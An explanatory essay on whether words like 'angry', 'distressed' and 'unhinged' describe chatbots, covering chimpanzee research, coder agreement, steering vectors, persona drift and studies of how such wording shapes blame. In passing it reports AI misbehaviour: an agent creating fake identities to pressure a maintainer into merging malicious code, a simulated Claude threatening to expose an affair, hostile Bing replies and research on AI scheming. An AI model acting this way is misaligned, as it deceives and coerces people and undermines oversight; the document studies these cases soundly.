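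His best example concerns two chimpanzees who attacked people. The staff agreed that Bimba attacked out of anger and Pati out of hate. They remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy. But a record of the attacks showed that Bimba had made more unprovoked attacks than Pati and had often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. Some of the attacks were impossible to tell apart. The two differed in how they behaved the rest of the time. Bimba sought out people and liked to be petted, while Pati had a long history of attacks and made few friendly approaches. "Anger" therefore described a departure from Bimba's usual behavior.

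The staff usually declined to name an emotion. Kambi had lived there as long as Bimba, but they could find no pattern in her occasional aggression and called her a "screw-ball". Frank, an unusually trusting animal, once spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm before biting it. The staff discussed the attack repeatedly but never agreed on an emotion behind it.

By this standard, "Bing became angry", like "turned hostile", requires a baseline of how the system usually replied when users corrected it. The quarrel about *Avatar* might have been a departure from its usual behavior, like one of Bimba's attacks, or an alarming event that nobody knew enough to name, like Frank's.

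Hebb did not run a controlled experiment. He gives no figures for how well newcomers handled the animals, and his colleagues discussed the chimpanzees every day, so they were not independent judges. The false memory of Bimba's attacks also suggests that adopting a word can distort the evidence for it. Hebb wanted researchers to start from such words and then identify the behavior that had prompted them, so that others could check.

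### Does the comparison carry over to chatbots?

One objection is that chimpanzees, unlike chatbots, are our relatives. They have brains and bodies much like ours, so when a chimpanzee behaves like an angry person, a similar mechanism may well be responsible. Hebb relied on this similarity himself when he wrote that jealousy was nonsense in an earthworm but not in a primate.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "etiological strategy" for arguments of this kind, which appeal to a system's causal history. It distinguishes them from arguments that language models fail to generalize as a system with real mental states would. In reply to both, it defends "modest inflationism", the view that people can ascribe mental states to language models, as they already do to animals, without claiming that these states are the same as human ones.

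Unlike earthworms, chatbots learn from human text, in which people who make accusations often go on to reject excuses and demand apologies. This gives some reason to expect a chatbot's hostile replies to follow the same order, which would make "angry" useful for predicting what it says next. But learning from human text also weakens the case that the chatbot feels anger, because it explains how a model could produce angry sentences without feeling any. It is mainly a reason to expect similar text, rather than the shared mechanism that an earthworm's common ancestry with humans would suggest.

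First impressions are also less reliable with chatbots than with chimpanzees. Hebb noted that a chimpanzee's scream may only be a greeting for food, that a sputtering noise with the lips is usually friendly, and that people read chimpanzees' faces even worse than human ones. Observers noticed the resemblance to human emotion only after weeks, from how the animals' acts fitted together. A chatbot can produce a perfectly human sentence in its first reply, but it is uncertain whether its behavior follows a human pattern over a longer period.

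Later research on chimpanzees shows how badly such judgments can go wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but researchers had not worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had similarly been responding to its trainer's breathing.

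Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They object that studies often rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, and use mental words that the results do not support. "Deceived", for example, should mean that a system gave false information while privately representing the truth, and many studies cannot show that the system represented the truth. They don't want to ban such words. They also accept that models may copy human schemes from their training data.

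This criticism applies strongly to Roose's conversation with Bing. He asked for a "shadow self" and for destructive fantasies, which is much plainer prompting than a cue a horse picks up from its trainer's breathing. The quarrel about *Avatar* is better evidence because the user had only asked when the film was showing, but it is still an anecdote, and nobody reported how many users corrected Bing that week and got a polite reply.

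Human words worked for describing chimpanzees' tempers but misled people about their language. One likely reason is that the animals' behavior exposed mistakes about temper. Someone who wrongly believed that a chimpanzee was friendly could get bitten, while a researcher who read too much into "water bird" faced no similar correction and had a good story to tell.

### Three tests for a character word

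These arguments suggest three tests for the word "angry" that don't require first settling what a chatbot is. Independent observers should agree on when the word applies, the word should predict behavior in new situations, and when someone intervenes, the behavior should change in the way the word implies.

For the first test, two coders could read the same transcripts separately, without seeing any headlines, and mark each one as hostile or not. The percentage on which they agree is misleading by itself, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

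kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two coders mark 100 transcripts, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: hostile | Second coder: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: hostile | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| First coder: not hostile | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 transcripts, calling 30 hostile and 50 not hostile, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first coder calls 42 percent hostile and the second 38 percent. If they marked transcripts at random at those rates, both would say "hostile" 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16 of the time and both would say "not hostile" 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.36 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. This means the coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

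The correction for chance matters even more when hostile replies are rare, as they probably are in ordinary use. Suppose instead that both coders say yes to 2 transcripts and no to 90, and that each alone says yes to another 4. They agree on 92 percent of the transcripts, but chance alone would produce 88.7 percent agreement, so kappa is only about 0.29.

High agreement would show that people use the word consistently, but not that they are right about a cause or a feeling. The Yerkes staff agreed completely that Bimba was angry, yet they misremembered how she attacked. Viewers of a classic animation, mentioned by Freire and colleagues, saw simple geometric shapes pursue, fear and escape one another. Coders who agree that a transcript sounds hostile agree about its tone, and they could also agree about the tone of a page from a novel.

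The second test, which is harder to pass, is whether the character word helps people predict the chatbot's behavior. Researchers could show people the first half of many conversations and ask them to predict how the chatbot will respond when the user apologizes, changes the subject or starts again. Some forecasters would get the description "the chatbot is angry", and others a plain one, such as "the last three replies accused the user". If the first group made better predictions, the character word would have added useful information. The forecasters must predict situations they haven't seen, because almost any word can be made to fit a conversation that is already over.

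Roose's transcript illustrates such a comparison. The description "in love" predicts that the theme will return after he changes the subject, as it did, while "matches the user's tone" predicts that it will fade. But "repeats whatever already fills the conversation" also predicts that the theme will return, and it doesn't require romance. To distinguish this description from "in love", someone could fill a conversation with an equally repetitive but unromantic subject and see whether the chatbot returned to it just as persistently.

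The third test is to change a condition and see what else changes. An accident at Yerkes shows why this is useful. Hebb's colleagues were showing alarming objects to a chimpanzee called Soda, who had taken to collecting her food, moving about ten feet away and gazing calmly in another direction, possibly out of boredom. Twice, a box lid dropped with a small noise and she jumped back, although such noises affected her less at other times. Her reaction suggested that she had been ready to take fright while she looked calm, which observers could not have learned just by watching her.

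Researchers can intervene much more precisely with a chatbot, because they can edit the conversation and run it again. They could make the user's objection in the *Avatar* quarrel more polite, or delete Bing's own accusing lines and leave the user's messages unchanged. If hostility depended on provocation, the politer objection should reduce it. If only deleting Bing's lines had any effect, the model was probably continuing its own earlier text. As a control for stories about shutdown and sabotage, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping the conflict between two instructions but making it about recommending desserts. A similar control for Bing would have a user dispute something trivial that has nothing to do with the chatbot's competence. Several laboratories have also altered the activity inside a model directly.

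### Why passing the tests would not establish feeling

A chatbot could pass all three tests and feel nothing. An actor improvising the part of a furious king would pass them too. The audience would agree that the king was angry, could guess what he would do next, and would see him soften when another player offered a gift, but they still wouldn't know whether the actor was angry. Summerfield and colleagues use a similar comparison and add that a stage role does not predict how an actor will behave elsewhere. The audience could at least ask the actor after the show whether he was angry, whereas a chatbot's answer to that question would be more generated text.

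Failing the tests would not prove that feeling was absent either. The Yerkes staff could not fit Kambi's attacks into any pattern, but this was not evidence that she felt nothing during them.

Whether a chatbot feels anger depends on what consciousness requires, and no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Functionalists think the right organization is enough, whatever a system is made of, while others think consciousness depends on biological mechanisms or on being a living body. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey they cite, the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100.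 Better agreement between coders should not much change anyone's view of whether chatbots feel anger. A functionalist might learn something from the third test, because interventions inside a model can reveal how it is organized, but someone who thinks feeling requires a living body would not.

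## Do chatbots show the patterns these words name?

Researchers have measured some of the patterns that character words seem to name, either by running similar conversations many times or by reading and altering the numbers inside a model as it writes. The clearest results are about distress, which is the closest word to what reporters called Gemini's "self-loathing".

### Distress after repeated rejection

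*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) defines emotional distress as explicit expressions of frustration, despair, self-deprecation and similar feelings in a model's replies. Anyone with the transcripts can apply this definition without assuming anything about the model's inner state.

In the researchers' basic experiment, a model gets a task and a scripted user rejects every answer. The longest version uses a number puzzle with no solution and seven messages like "No, that's not right. Try again." Other versions use sarcastic or aggressive rejections, questions of fact or opinion, or prompts from real users. The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models, and a language model scored every reply from 0 to 10. A reply that scored 1 or 2 might apologize for repeated failures, while replies near 10 were breakdowns that made little sense.

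In the longest version, over 70 percent of the runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or higher. The figure was below 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, including the Claude, GPT and Grok models. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced long self-critical apologies, with words like "unacceptable" and "inexcusable", but it did not start writing nonsense as Gemma did.

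This behavior is regular enough to make "distressed" a useful word for these models under these conditions, but the same numbers show that the word is misleading for chatbots in general. The results also cast some doubt on Google's explanation that a looping bug caused Gemini's insults, because Gemini produced similar self-criticism here within a few turns and without any loop.

Soligo and colleagues then looked for the stage of training that produced the pattern. They cut off distressed Gemma replies about 20 tokens in, while the text was still neutral, and had several models continue them. The finished version of Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6 percent of its continuations. Gemma before post-training did so in 2 percent, and the finished versions of two other models, Qwen and OLMo, did so in none. Post-training seems to have amplified the pattern in Gemma and reduced it in the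 other two. The researchers had no access to Google's training data, so they could not say which part of it was responsible.

The researchers could also remove most of Gemma's frustration. Telling it to stay calm helped only partly. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favor one of two replies to the same question, worked much better. After training on just 280 pairs of replies, all about number puzzles, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across all the test conditions. But when the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extreme breakdown, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

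*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found the same basic effect. Four bare rejections of answers to ordinary requests raised judged frustration by 4.25 points. All of the paper's indicators of distress rose, but where the effect was largest depended on the indicator. "Distress" may therefore cover several patterns that only partly overlap. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outputs reflect coherent internal states, role-play, or the way people express frustration in the training data.

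### How researchers find a trait inside a model

Experiments like these study a model only through its inputs and outputs. Other researchers look for a trait in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) searched two open models for 53 traits, including "angry", "impolite" and "sycophantic". They followed a method that the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* had made popular.

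To find a direction for anger, they first have the model answer a set of questions under an instruction to show the trait, and then under an instruction not to. They record the activations at one layer while the model writes each answer, and average them separately for the two sets. The direction is the difference:

direction = average activation for angry answers − average activation for other answers

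Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the activations averaged (3, 1) for the angry answers and (1, 2) for the others, subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (2, −1). The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subject of the questions, and leave what differs.

In the last step, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answers and see whether the text changes. In the small example, adding half the direction to an activation of (2, 2) would give (3, 1.5). Zeng and colleagues tried multiples from 0.5 to 2.5, and a language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Researchers can also weaken a trait. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o in which adjusting a single "toxic persona" feature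 could either amplify or suppress misbehavior.

Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 without steering and gains little from it. A trait is "steerable" if it starts lower and steering adds at least 10 points, and "intractable" if it starts lower and no steering raises it much. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general personality traits were steerable and three were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven natural and four intractable. The nineteenth, "evil", failed at the first step because the model refused to produce examples, but a direction taken from a retrained copy of the model still produced the trait.

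A steerable trait is one that the model does not usually show. If "angry" is steerable in a model, then the model can produce angry text and something identifiable inside it controls how angry that text is. A headline about an "angry chatbot" implies nearly the opposite, that the system tends to behave angrily. The evidence for that would be a high anger score without steering.

According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Anthropic researchers applied related methods to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of the conversation and influence what the model writes. Anthropic called them "functional emotions" and did not claim that Claude feels anything.

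*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* accepts part of this and disputes the rest. It objects that the representations are more uniform than the brain activity behind human emotions, and that they alter Claude's output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as an emotion does in an animal. The second objection is more serious for news writing, because readers who learn that someone is desperate expect much more than a change in wording. The first seems less damaging, because an unusually consistent representation could be a better guide to behavior than a human emotion is.

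An "anger" representation may also track the user's anger, so its activity alone does not mean that the next reply will be angry. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* partly addresses this problem by using only input texts without emotion words. Any difference in activations should then come from the emotion the model is expressing rather than from the input.

### Drifting away from the usual persona

"Unhinged" suggests a departure from normal, and *The Assistant Axis* comes close to measuring one. Three open models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and the paper averaged each model's activations for each role. It then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. This gives a direction from other characters toward the default assistant, and a reply's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its usual persona.

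Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When asked as an "economist" where it came from, Qwen normally said that a lab at Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The models also drifted without any push. The researchers had other AI systems act as users in 100 conversations for each of four kinds of topic, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near their usual persona while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The messages that tended to come before a drift included demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experience.

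Kevin Roose sent Bing that kind of message when he asked about its "shadow self". His transcript fits less well with another finding, that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell. On that basis, his questions about films and programming languages should have brought back the ordinary assistant, as his request for a garden rake did. The study did not include Bing's model, so its findings can suggest an explanation for the conversation but cannot confirm one.

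The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied with a harmful request that followed (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Keeping activations from falling below a typical value on the axis cut harmful replies to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The three models tested were far from the most capable of their time, and the simulated users may not write as people do.

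### What models report and what they do

A character word is most useful if one trait predicts others, as it does to some extent in people. Marks and colleagues think this often works for AI assistants. In their main example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm people, which is unrelated to code. They reason that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's program is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider effect disappeared, as this explanation predicts.

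Other behavior is harder to explain in terms of character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, then apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute such outputs to a model trying and failing to portray a character. That may be right, but the explanation needs a way to tell in advance which outputs express the character and which fail to portray it. Otherwise, almost any reply would be compatible with the explanation.

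Questionnaires give much less support to the idea of a coherent character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models standard personality tests, then tasks that psychologists use to study the same traits. To measure sycophancy, for example, they posed a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether the answer changed. Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent had the same direction as in humans, about what would be expected by chance.

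Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as far more agreeable, but in most of the tests they were no more likely to give in to the user. The study mainly tested whether traits predict behavior as they do in people, but a trait could predict a model's behavior in some other way. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82 percent of the time, so the gap between self-description and behavior may be narrower in some larger models.

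Chatbots' descriptions of themselves barely matched how people rated their replies, even on a questionnaire written for chatbots rather than a human personality test. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the same models' replies was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters found it slightly more guarded.

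The raters' judgments correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, so they were not just noise. Observers could see stable differences in caution between models that did not appear in the models' self-descriptions. Researchers have not settled how general this gap between self-description and behavior is, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is about when and why self-reports do predict behavior. For now, a sample of a chatbot's replies is better evidence that it is cautious or rude than its answer to a question about itself. "I'm in love with you" is even weaker evidence, because it came from one conversation and nobody asked the question again in others.

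### When the judge looks for the same word

Most of these measurements are partly circular. Researchers find an "angry" direction by telling a model to be angry, then check it by asking a model to rate how angry the answers are. A high score shows that the model and the judge associate similar text with the word, which is unsurprising if they learned from similar human writing. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as both the judge and one of the two models under study. They compared its scores with another judge's on three traits and found similar trends, but "angry" was not among them.

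*PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, calls this problem "evaluation circularity" and addresses it with human ratings. Three experts supplied 60 ratings per trait, and the average correlation with the automatic judge's scores was 0.91. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts for "evil". One agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. These were easy cases, since the judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70.

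Judges are less reliable on finer distinctions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that small differences in their numerical scores are untrustworthy, and uses a judge only to sort texts into three groups. Even then, about a fifth of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong by human judgment. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) found that asking for a single overall verdict was part of the problem. On its harder personality benchmark, a Qwen judge scored 0.36 on a strict measure of accuracy when it gave one overall rating, and about 0.6 when it rated only the task, the stance or the style.

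Language models may also share biases that people lack. Contreras uses "responsiveness" to mean roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The models' self-descriptions on this trait correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The difference rests on 25 models and a single statistical test, so Contreras treats it as suggestive.

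Human ratings do not completely remove the circularity, because the raters also know which word they are looking for. To find out whether the word predicts anything else, researchers need to measure behavior outside its definition.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports a rare example. The study used probes, small programs that read a model's activations, trained on separate stories about setbacks without misbehavior. The model broke rules more often after rejections, and the probes' readings predicted this. If that result holds up, "frustrated" can describe more than a model's tone. But the effect did not extend to an arithmetic task, where the model corrected errors as well after rejection as before. Marks and colleagues mention a similar link in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose expressions of panic while playing Pokémon seemed to go with worse decisions.

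### From the laboratory to a viral transcript

Episodes in public use can differ from these experiments. Ordinary users cannot add a direction to a chatbot's activations, so steering shows only what a model could produce under unusual conditions. The rejection experiments are more realistic, because people do tell chatbots that they are wrong. But few people would do so seven times about an unsolvable puzzle, so Gemma's rate of over 70 percent does not estimate how often its users see a breakdown. In the compiler case that PC Gamer reported, Gemini was working alone, with no user rejecting its answers. Its failed attempts may have had the same effect as rejections, but the experiments did not test that.

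A single viral transcript comes from real use, but it shows only that a chatbot behaved erratically at least once. People share the strangest conversations and leave out thousands of dull ones, so the number of screenshots in circulation is a poor measure of how often such conversations happen.

Laboratory tests can miss rare behavior for a similar reason. Suppose researchers ran 4,000 independent conversations and found no threats. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000, or 0.075 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that held ten million conversations a day would make threats in 7,500 of them. The company's report that its tests found no threats and daily news reports of new ones could therefore both be accurate.

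Rerunning a viral conversation, such as the *Avatar* quarrel, many times would combine the strengths of both kinds of evidence. But this requires access to the version of the chatbot that produced the episode, and companies change their systems often, sometimes within days of the news.

### Which words have a measured counterpart?

**"Distressed"** has the best support, at least for Gemma and Gemini models after repeated rejection. Researchers know roughly how often the pattern appears in their tests, which models show it and how to reduce it in Gemma. "Self-critical" fits Gemini's vocabulary even better. "Self-loathing" also implies a feeling toward a self, which none of the experiments measured.

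**Hostile.** *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found a working "hostile" direction in all nine models it tested, including GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The effect sizes ranged from 18 to 3,752, but they can't be used to rank the models by hostility because the range largely reflects how each model's numbers are arranged. Hostility is therefore a measurable property of text that researchers can increase, but these results don't show how often any public chatbot becomes hostile by itself.

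**Angry.** Soligo and colleagues also had an AI system test how several open models responded to dismissal and threats, and a judge scored the conversations for anger, fear, depression and frustration. Gemma scored highest on fear, depression and frustration, but not on anger. Yet one of its breakdowns included the words "THIS is my last time with YOU", which a reporter could easily describe as furious. A reader who thought Gemma was an angry model would expect it to attack the user, but it directed most of its outbursts at itself.

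Zeng and colleagues found that a tendency to invent facts was among the traits that steering increased most. The word "hallucinated" misleadingly describes this as a matter of perception, but invented facts are easier to verify than a mood, because a researcher can check the output against the facts.

The nearest evidence for "in love" is two conversations in *The Assistant Axis*. As an isolated simulated user expressed growing attachment, Llama's replies came to include "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Qwen wrote to another isolated user, "I will be with you forever". Both models were following the user's lead, and two examples can't show how often this happens. Love is also directed at a particular person, so to find a counterpart to that, researchers would have to show that a model wrote differently to two users who had sent the same messages.

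The closest measure of "unhinged" is a model's distance from its assistant persona, but the match is poor. A model moved about as far from its usual persona when it played an angel as when it played a demon, though it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. If faulty arithmetic caused ChatGPT's gibberish, that episode might not count as a change of persona. Even if "unhinged" means a mixture of rage, confusion and exaggeration, researchers cannot assume that it corresponds to the sum of those traits. When Zeng and colleagues added two directions at once, the combination sometimes weakened both traits. "Unhinged" is not among their 53 traits, and researchers would have to decide which outputs the word covers before adding it.

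## Do these words change what readers believe and whom they blame?

A character word can affect readers whether or not it fits the chatbot. Critics say phrases like "the chatbot went rogue" lead people to blame the product and forget the company that made it. Researchers can test this claim by giving different people different wordings. Most such experiments have found little or no effect, but none tested words like "unhinged" or "in love" in a news story.

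### The "going rogue" argument

In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) objects to the phrase in the title. He wrote the column after the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Ahmed argues that such language suits AI companies, because if the public thinks agents act autonomously, the responsibility of the people who build them "dissipates". He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks the phrase "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is", and the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designers, deployers, business customers and users can each point to somebody else.

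Writing for EPIC, an American privacy group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) also argue in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that talk of sentient tools implies that the tools are responsible, which helps companies distance themselves from harms that include users' deaths. They want the law to treat chatbots as products whose makers are liable. Brookings points out that the sentence "AI makes a decision" merges a system's output with a person's or institution's later choice to act on it. The sentence doesn't mention whoever made that choice or the people who chose the training data and the thresholds.

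That last criticism holds whatever readers think, because a sentence that leaves out the company contains less information. But the accountability argument holds only if the wording makes readers hold the system more responsible and, as a result, the company less responsible. Readers could easily do the first without the second. Calling a dog vicious doesn't usually excuse its owner, and it may make the owner look worse. MSNBC called Grok a monster in a headline that blamed Elon Musk for creating it.

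"Rogue" may also convey something true, that a model did something nobody had asked for. The institute wrote that risks had shown up in its tests "without specific prompting", although Seth told the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If a model did act unasked, readers need to know that, and they wouldn't learn it from a report that mentioned only a faulty product.

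*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, cites Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The attempt failed, and the ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for the rest of its website. Headlines about rogue chatbots are therefore more likely to affect public opinion, and perhaps juries, than to affect how a judge reads the law.

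### Matched articles with and without human-like language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such wording. The researchers edited three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and films, into two versions each. The human-like version of one article says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them". In the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs that suit people and rewrote sentences in which the system acts by itself to say that people use it.

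Each of 718 American adults without computer science training read one of the four resulting packets, which were seven or eight pages long. Another 97 read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harm in six short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The table shows the average ranks given by people who read about language models, from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least).

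| Party | Human-like text: before → after | Plain text: before → after | Bayes factor for no effect, language models | Bayes factor for no effect, both technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.77 → 1.72 | 1.85 → 1.75 | 2.64 | 6.67 |
| Developer or deployer | 2.06 → 2.09 | 1.97 → 2.01 | 4.91 | 6.36 |
| AI system | 2.17 → 2.19 | 2.18 → 2.25 | 2.82 | 7.32 |

The human-like text made the AI seem more responsible than the plain text did, as critics would expect, but only by about 0.06 of a rank. Among people who read about recommendation systems, it made the AI seem less responsible, by about 0.04 of a rank.

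A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the results if wording has no effect / probability of the results if it has some effect

The figure of 7.32 means the results are about seven times as probable if wording makes no difference to the AI's rank than if it does. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 88 percent confident that there is no effect. Hou and colleagues treat values below 3 as inconclusive. When they combined both technologies, the results favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including people's fear of losing control of AI and their view of its effect on society.

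The evidence about blame is weaker for language models alone, where the figures for the user and the AI fall below 3. It also depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed. They assumed a typical effect of about a quarter of a rank. When they halved that, the figure for developers in the language-model articles fell from 4.91 to 2.60. The results are good evidence against a large immediate effect on blame, but they don't rule out a small one.

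The study included the articles about danger to check whether one session of reading could change people's views, and it did. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favor of a real change, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. But the same articles hardly changed the responsibility rankings. The evidence favored no change for users and developers and was inconclusive for the AI. The check therefore shows that the attitude questions could detect a change within an hour, but it doesn't show this for the blame question. Rankings can also miss changes in how much blame readers assign. A reader who assigned a company 90 percent of the blame before reading and 60 percent afterwards would rank it first both times.

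The edited articles also differ from incident reports. They were neutral explanations of how the technology works, and their human-like wording was largely verbs like "understand" and "learn", which describe thought rather than temper. The packet about danger was the closest to incident news. It described Microsoft's Tay and a simulated test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues wrote no plain version of that packet, so nobody can tell how much of its effect came from the wording rather than the events.

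### Stories in which something goes wrong

Experiments on accidents give some reason to expect that wording affects blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe one by the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky. Some people read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more, a result another team later replicated. Reporters make a similar choice when they write "a car hit a cyclist" instead of "a driver hit a cyclist", which leaves out the person. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because anyone can infer that Mrs. Smith knocked over the candle or that somebody was driving the car, but a reader of "Grok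 praised Hitler" can't infer that xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions the night before.

Petersen and Almor tested this kind of wording by giving 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the company had designed the chatbot and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

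The researchers conclude that agent wording leads people to hold companies less responsible, but their evidence is weak. The company's average rating was slightly higher with agent wording (72) than with tool wording (69), the opposite of the effect they report. The AI's averages were 50 and 49. The reported effect on the company appears only in a statistical model that also includes the students' experience with AI, and the estimated effect of wording in such a model may not describe the average reader. In the same model, students with little experience of AI appeared to blame the AI more when the story presented it as an agent.

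The experiment was also small. Each version had about 60 readers, and ratings of the company had a standard deviation of about 23 points. By the usual formula, an experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between average ratings. It could easily miss a 5-point difference, which might still matter for a story that millions of people read.

An earlier experiment did find clear effects, although it was about art. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case of a computer-generated portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. Some readers read about an artist who used an AI as a tool, and others read about an AI that was itself the artist. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, much as the accountability argument predicts, but they also assigned more to the technologist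 who had created the learning algorithm. When readers divided up a fine or a reward, the second group likewise assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist.

An AI company does not clearly resemble any one of these people. It creates the model, as the technologist did, but it also runs the chatbot and chooses its instructions, which is closer to the artist's role. The two descriptions differed in more than vocabulary, because the agent version had the AI taking independent actions. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of those actions from that of the words.

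### Wording can change a belief without changing blame

Critics also worry that human-like language makes people trust AI too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* tested this by asking 954 people to choose between invented products in eight pairs, such as two tutoring apps. Each pair had one product described in human-like language and one described plainly. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description, though there were exceptions that seemed to depend on the product. In the first of its two studies, when asked which product they would personally trust, people chose recommendation and assistant software described as able to think between 54 and 64 percent of the time.

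In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described driving situations involving AI assistance and asked about trust and blame. People who had read "trustworthy" were more inclined to agree that such systems care about our well-being, but the label made almost no difference to how blameworthy people found the AI (3.50 against 3.52 on a five-point scale). The answers about caring may have repeated what people had just read, since the guidelines said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

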